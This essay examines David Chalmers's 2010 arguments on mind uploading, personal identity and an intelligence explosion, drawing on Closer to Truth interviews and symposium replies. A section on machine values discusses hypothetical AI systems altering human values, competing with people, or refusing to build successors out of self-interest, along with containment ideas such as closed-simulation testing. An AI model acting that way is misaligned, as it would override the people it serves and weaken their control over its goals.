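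Chalmers thinks people should judge reconstruction much as they judge other uploads that aren't gradual. It lacks the unbroken series of intermediate stages that makes him confident about gradual uploading, and he doesn't estimate its chances. Judging it this way seems reasonable for someone who left a detailed brain scan. It is less convincing for someone who left only letters and films, since many different minds could have produced the same letters, and the machine would have to invent whatever the records don't show. Because later generations may not bother to rebuild everyone, Chalmers jokes that his strategy is to write about uploading, so that they will bring him back "if only to prove me wrong."

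### Survival in the Closer to Truth interviews

No Closer to Truth transcript shows Chalmers discussing uploading or personal identity. Closer to Truth's *Persons and Selves* names him as a contributor and includes the season 4 episode "Is the Person All Material?", but *Personal Identity*, its guide closest to Dave's predicament, does not list him among its ten contributors. A better source is Clearer Thinking's podcast *Virtual reality, simulation theory, consciousness, and identity* (2023), in which he is asked how to think about identity if selves can split or have duplicates.

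A comparison with the paper therefore has to rely on the physics segment, which covers only the groundwork. In both, Chalmers treats experience as something beyond physical structure. The segment doesn't include cases like DigiDave, the hundred months or the reconstructed Einstein. But one remark in it could mislead a viewer about identity. Chalmers tells Kuhn to think of his proposal about quantum collapse as "an updated version of Descartes" (Closer To Truth publishes the transcript). Descartes believed in souls, and a soul would settle Dave's case, because Dave would be wherever his soul went. But Chalmers's dualism has no souls, and its laws wouldn't identify either BioDave or DigiDave as the original.

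### Kuhn's five duplicates

Kuhn imagines that a perfect procedure makes five conscious duplicates of him. All five insist that they are Robert Kuhn, and so does the original, who can't prove that he has the better claim. Kuhn then asks what the original would notice.

Kuhn sees four possible outcomes of being duplicated. He might notice nothing, in which case the duplicates are "super-identical twins" whose lives diverge from his at once. His awareness might spread over all six bodies and merge into one blurred picture. It might jump between them or break into fragments. Or it might vanish, leaving six people who are all mistaken about being Kuhn. He thinks the first is most likely. On his current page for Closer To Truth, he concludes that the duplicates would enlarge his family but not make him immortal. If someone then destroyed the original, his awareness would almost certainly end,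 whatever the duplicates said.

This is the BioDave argument with more copies, and the extra copies raise a further problem for the closest-continuer theory. If the original dies and leaves one duplicate, that duplicate is the closest continuer. If he leaves five equally good ones, none is closest, so the theory seems to imply that making four more copies would prevent him from surviving.

Kuhn's test can't show that the duplicates are only twins, because everyone expects the original to notice nothing, including people who think Kuhn would survive six times over. A duplicate would also report no break, since he would remember lying down for the procedure and waking up somewhere else. Kuhn treats the original's point of view as decisive, and Parfit's reply disputes that.

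He also doesn't answer the gradual argument. He discusses silicon neurons only as a test of whether consciousness would last. If it would last, he still has to explain at what point in Dave's hundred months a twin takes Dave's place.

Kuhn has become a little less certain. In the 2016 essay on Closer To Truth, he judged that virtual immortality would never be possible for him. He now says "perhaps", and wonders whether his intuition makes him a kind of dualist, a label he isn't comfortable with. He would still enjoy sending duplicates of himself to explore the galaxy, as long as the original wasn't destroyed.

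### Replies from the Brain Preservation Foundation

The Brain Preservation Foundation promotes research into preserving brains for possible uploading. Its president, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, wrote for the same issue of *Skeptic* magazine as Kuhn. Hayworth (2015), in *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading*, responds to Peter Kassan, who had called uploading a fantasy that misunderstands brains and computer models. Hayworth's colleague Michael Cerullo wrote the reply to Kuhn, which the foundation dates to September 2016.

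Hayworth's view of identity is clearer in an earlier essay, *Killed by Bad Philosophy*. He imagines people a century from now asking why their grandparents let themselves die when science had already shown that the pattern of neural circuitry was "the seat of the self". If the self is that pattern, saving the pattern saves the person. Chalmers's twin example challenges this view because the twin has the same pattern but is somebody else. Hayworth could reply that a pattern can exist in two places at once, but he would need to add something like Parfit's account of survival, which can't be derived from facts about circuitry alone.

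Cerullo defends such an account. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Not All Theories of Consciousness Are Created Equal*, he first points out that Kuhn is pessimistic about uploading even though most of the theories of consciousness on Kuhn's list favour it. That is a fair complaint about the list, but Kuhn's worry about duplicates would remain even if every theory on it favoured conscious uploads.

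Cerullo argues that a person can branch, and that exact copies would share the original's identity. His evidence comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres. He thinks that anyone who ties identity to biology must say either that these patients have lost their identity, which the patients strongly deny, or that only one hemisphere is conscious. This supports what Chalmers considers the optimist's best reply. But both halves of a split brain are original tissue, and many researchers doubt that the operation creates two people at all. Even if it does, a biological theorist can accept that a living brain can divide and still deny that anyone could branch into a computer. Cerullo himself says there is more room for doubt about identity than about consciousness.

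### Pigliucci and Schneider

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci answered Chalmers's chapter in the same 2014 book, and his Closer To Truth segment, *Massimo Pigliucci*, is in a playlist on transhumanism. He mostly disputes the assumption that an upload would be conscious. He takes the biological view, but compares consciousness to photosynthesis instead of digestion. If he is right, the question of identity never arises, but his comparison has no bearing on whether Dave would survive as a conscious upload. He also holds that an upload that leaves the original alive is obviously a duplicate. This is the first of the four claims above, and Parfit's reply applies here too.

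The philosopher Susan Schneider, who discusses the subject with Kuhn in Closer To Truth's *Susan Schneider on Virtual Immortality*, disputes that a person could survive uploading. Kuhn's page for Closer To Truth quotes her criticism of "patternism", the idea that a person is a kind of program that could run on other hardware. She argues that staying the same person also requires "spatiotemporal continuity", an unbroken path through space and time. An upload in a distant computer has no such path back to the original brain, so it would be an "unwitting imposter".

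This is a good objection to destructive uploading, and it gives the pessimist a reason why the intermediate stages matter. It is much weaker against gradual replacement inside the skull, where an unbroken path leads from the first neuron to the last chip. The version in which the chips' work moves by radio to a computer elsewhere falls between these two cases. Chalmers treats the location of the hardware as a detail, but on Schneider's view Dave's survival could depend on it.

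The computer scientist Jason Resch agrees with Schneider that the answer depends on the right theory of personal identity, and chooses a theory that guarantees survival. He combines functionalism with universalism, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff's view that all conscious experience belongs equally to a single subject. Dave would then survive as DigiDave, but he would also survive as his neighbours, so he would not need to upload to live on.

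## Machines more intelligent than people: the 2010 argument and the interviews

More than half of Chalmers's 2010 paper is about machines more intelligent than people. He discusses uploading late in the paper, as a way for people to keep pace with those machines.

Chalmers starts from a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself. Chalmers breaks this reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

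1. There will be AI (before long, barring defeaters).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, barring defeaters).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, barring defeaters).
4. So there will be AI++ (before too long, barring defeaters).

In the 2010 argument, "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

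### Getting to AI and AI+

Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first, the emulation argument, is that the brain, like every other organ, is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws. People will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves, and a simulation that behaves like a person counts as AI. The second, the evolutionary argument, is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

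The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if engineers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since, as he points out, better sex doesn't lead to smarter babies. Machine learning probably is extendible, because whoever trains a human-level AI can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and will probably have a more intelligent system soon afterwards.

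Brain emulation gives reason to expect AI but little direct reason to expect AI+, because emulating an average brain more accurately still produces an average mind. Chalmers answers that emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and that researchers could experiment on them, all of which would speed up the search for an extendible method. That is plausible, but it means another method has to replace emulation once AI reaches the human level.

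### Ten percent per generation

In a simple example, the best human designer scores 100 and people build a machine that scores 110. If each machine then builds one 10 percent more capable than itself, the scores run 110, 121, 133, 146, and the tenth machine scores 259. The forty-ninth passes 10,000, a hundred times the human score. Chalmers gives a hundred as an example of the multiple that AI++ might require.

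If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the scores run 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and never reach 122, so this world has AI+ but never AI++. If the gains shrink more slowly, to half of the original 10 percent, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the scores have no ceiling, but they take about 60 billion billion generations to reach 10,000. An intelligence explosion therefore needs gains that hold up well for several dozen generations, but they don't have to last forever.

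Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He suspects that the real gains would be more than proportionate. Alan Turing's ability as a designer was not so far above the average person's, he says, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive but can't establish a rate, because Turing built on other people's mathematics and engineering, and nobody knows how far above average he was on a scale like the one above.

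If each machine takes two years to design the next, getting from the first to the forty-ninth takes 96 years, which is too long to count as "soon after". If each machine also runs twice as fast as its maker, the steps take two years, then one, then six months, and so on, and all forty-eight take less than four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point, but Chalmers sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near those limits.

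The scores make sense only if intelligence is a single quantity, which many researchers dispute, so Chalmers also restates the argument without that assumption. This version requires only a capacity, such as programming ability, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of it, and other capacities that rise along with it. He finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise in this way than that happiness would. A system that is brilliant at programming need not be happy, although it might be able to create systems that are.

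### Dates and defeaters

Chalmers deliberately kept his dates loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" adds these together, allowing roughly another century. Bolder forecasters had expected the whole process to take decades. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts that extrapolate the growth of computing power, because he thought that finding the right algorithms was the harder problem and that nobody had come close to finding them. He wrote that human-level AI within three decades, by about 2040, would surprise him. He put the probability that it would arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half".

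Chalmers divides defeaters into circumstances and motives. The circumstances include a nuclear war that ends the research and a shortage of energy for the machines. As for motives, people could decide against building AI+ or ban it, and AI+ systems could decline to build successors because they see that doing so would not be in their interests. Chalmers considers motives the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen, but he doubts that a ban could hold indefinitely. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not block the research, since a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

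### Where consciousness comes in

In this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A superintelligent machine that produces designs, weapons and medicines will transform the world whether or not it experiences anything. Searle could therefore accept the conclusion and still deny that any such machine has a mind.

Consciousness matters more in deciding what people should do about the machines. Nobody could survive as an upload that had no conscious experience, and switching off a simulated world that contains conscious AI systems "would be a form of genocide".

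Consciousness might also affect whether human-level AI is possible at all. Chalmers says that perhaps the most important remaining objection to the emulation argument is that nonphysical processes help to run the brain and can't be emulated. The collapse proposal in his Closer to Truth physics segment gives experience just such a role. But in the paper, even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that a machine couldn't reproduce its contribution.

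### What values to give the machines

The values of the first AI+ systems may shape those of every later generation, so Chalmers would prefer the first ones to be emulated or enhanced humans. They would start with human values, whose faults are at least familiar. But he thinks a nonhuman system could easily come first, in which case its designers would have to choose its values. He suggests human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and much else that people value, such as science, peace and justice.

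Getting the wording right would be difficult. A machine that wants human values fulfilled might change people's values to ones that are easier to fulfil. If it instead wants the same things people want, it might compete with them. A machine could also be dangerous without being hostile. Chalmers does not expect humans to survive in the long run alongside a powerful machine that values science and is neutral about whether people exist.

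Designers who program an AI by hand could write its goals in directly, but those who use machine learning can only reward some kinds of action and hope the resulting system keeps acting that way. Even a machine with good values might fail to pass them on, for instance if an emergency forces it to build a powerful successor in a hurry. Chalmers therefore suggests giving early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. He also recommends testing early systems in a closed simulated world before giving them access to the real one. He concedes that competition may lead developers to ignore these precautions.

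All of this advice rests on the assumption that a highly intelligent machine could have any values at all, as David Hume's view of reason implies. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion", and people would have less to fear from the machines but also less control over the machines' values. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. Given that uncertainty, his precautions make sense, because little would be lost by taking them if Kant was right, and they could matter enormously if he was wrong.

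### Transhuman brains and extended minds

The Closer to Truth episodes nearest to this subject are about people with added technology. One is "What Would Transhuman Brains Mean?", which has no known transcript. Closer to Truth describes its topic as joining advanced electronics and AI to brain tissue to boost mental function as well as repair injuries.

In the 2010 paper, Chalmers mentions drugs, surgery, genetic changes, education and implants as ways to enhance a brain. He classes a person as artificial if their thinking relies partly on nonbiological components, so someone with good enough implants would count as AI+. Such people might discover further enhancements that nobody else could, and so begin an intelligence explosion. He expects this to be a first stage at best, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's design may limit what anyone can add to it.

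Chalmers also mentions a gentler kind of enhancement, in which the brain stays as it is and its surroundings become more sophisticated. The idea comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Closer to Truth made an episode about it with Chalmers, his co-author Andy Clark and the philosopher Raymond Tallis, and reissued the episode as a podcast, *What is Extended Mind?* (2025).

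Organism.earth has a transcript of Chalmers's segment in *What is Extended Mind?* (2018). He tells Kuhn that he used to remember phone numbers and now keeps them in his iPhone. He argues that the phone does the job his biological memory did, so if those memories were part of his mind, the phone is too. Kuhn objects that the phone is only a tool, no different from a note on paper or a cave wall, and isn't literally part of Chalmers's consciousness. Chalmers completely agrees about consciousness, but says that most of what a person knows is outside consciousness at any given moment, and compares the phone to that stored knowledge.

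When Kuhn asks what would follow, Chalmers suggests that taking someone's phone might be closer to assault than to theft, and that schools should let students use their devices in tests, since the person without the phone is "irrelevant". He also calls himself "a Cartesian at core", meaning he believes in an inner conscious self underneath all the extensions.

In the paper, Chalmers lists four possible futures for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, but thinks they would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually to match the machines' speed. Carrying better devices would therefore probably not be enough, although this segment alone might suggest otherwise, because a device such as a phone leaves the brain in place. If consciousness also stays inside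 the head, as he tells Kuhn it mostly does, the conscious part of an extended person would still run at the speed of neurons.

In *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, Vold says that Clark and Chalmers keep consciousness inside the body because it needs faster processing and more bandwidth than anything outside can provide. Vold argues that foreseeable technology could remove this obstacle. If so, the extended mind would start to look like gradual uploading.

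Chalmers's Closer to Truth interviews have no known counterpart to the paper's numbered argument, its dates and defeaters, its advice on machine values or its four futures. He was willing to discuss such topics in public. In March 2019 he and the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed whether superintelligence is possible. Brockman (2019), in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, puts the audience at more than 1,200. In a Closer to Truth interview a month later, Chalmers talked about mathematics.

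### Objections from the symposium

By Chalmers's count, about fifteen of the 26 commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium endorsed the idea of a singularity or treated it sympathetically, and about seven rejected it outright.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of the seven, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit, as in the example where the gains halve. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine has to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but McDermott can still ask why anyone should expect a series that meets the definition. Chalmers has a better answer to that question, which is that speed and numbers would still matter even if algorithms stopped improving. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years,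 and says that it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley had raised the same problem with an example. If people trained a "superteacher", who was better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers, then by Good's reasoning a teaching explosion should follow. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would limit the gains anyway. The comparison isn't exact, because AI designers can change the part of a system that corresponds to the brain. But it shows that Good's reasoning works only if improvements carry over from one generation to the next.

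Chalmers thinks his argument may depend largely on this point, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator concentrated on it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander may have come closer than Chalmers allows. Awret (2012) says in *Introduction*, the guest editor's survey of the commentaries, that Aleksander expected more intelligence to bring diminishing returns in design ability. In his reply to Aleksander, Chalmers instead addresses the claim that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds. He answers that evolution and machine learning can produce intelligence without such knowledge.

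The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so intelligence would eventually reach AI++ levels without any explosion. Chalmers calculates that three points a decade gives 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but falls far short of the gap between a person and a mouse. He sees no reason to expect culture to close the rest of that gap within centuries.

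Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a problem that led Chalmers to change his case. Intelligence might be so hard to evolve that it appears on only a handful of planets. Anyone asking how easily it evolves would still live on one of them, so the existence of humans is poor evidence that evolution produces intelligence easily. Intelligent animals on separate branches of evolution, such as octopuses, are better evidence. Chalmers has some sympathy with Shulman and Bostrom's replies to the problem, but he now gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation. He guesses, conservatively, that simulating individual brain cells well may take until 2100, with another century for the remaining details of the brain and one more for the body and its surroundings.

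### The premises in late 2026

AI has advanced through machine learning, not brain emulation, and developers now use their models to build the next ones. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Its model Claude writes 80 percent of its production code, according to Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. Favaro and Clark, who wrote the Anthropic report, say that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete doubles about every four months, up from every seven months earlier. If behaviour is the measure, machines have reached human level in some of the abilities that matter most to the argument, well before 2040. Because machine learning is an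 extendible method, the step to AI+ in those abilities also looks likely. The step to AI++ is harder to judge. In June 2026 people still set the goals, and Anthropic said that no system could yet develop its own successor unaided. The faster coding also doesn't show whether the gains from each generation to the next will stay steady, as in the 10 percent example, or shrink. The kind of defeater that Chalmers thought most likely is now under discussion too, since Anthropic's report calls for a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide.
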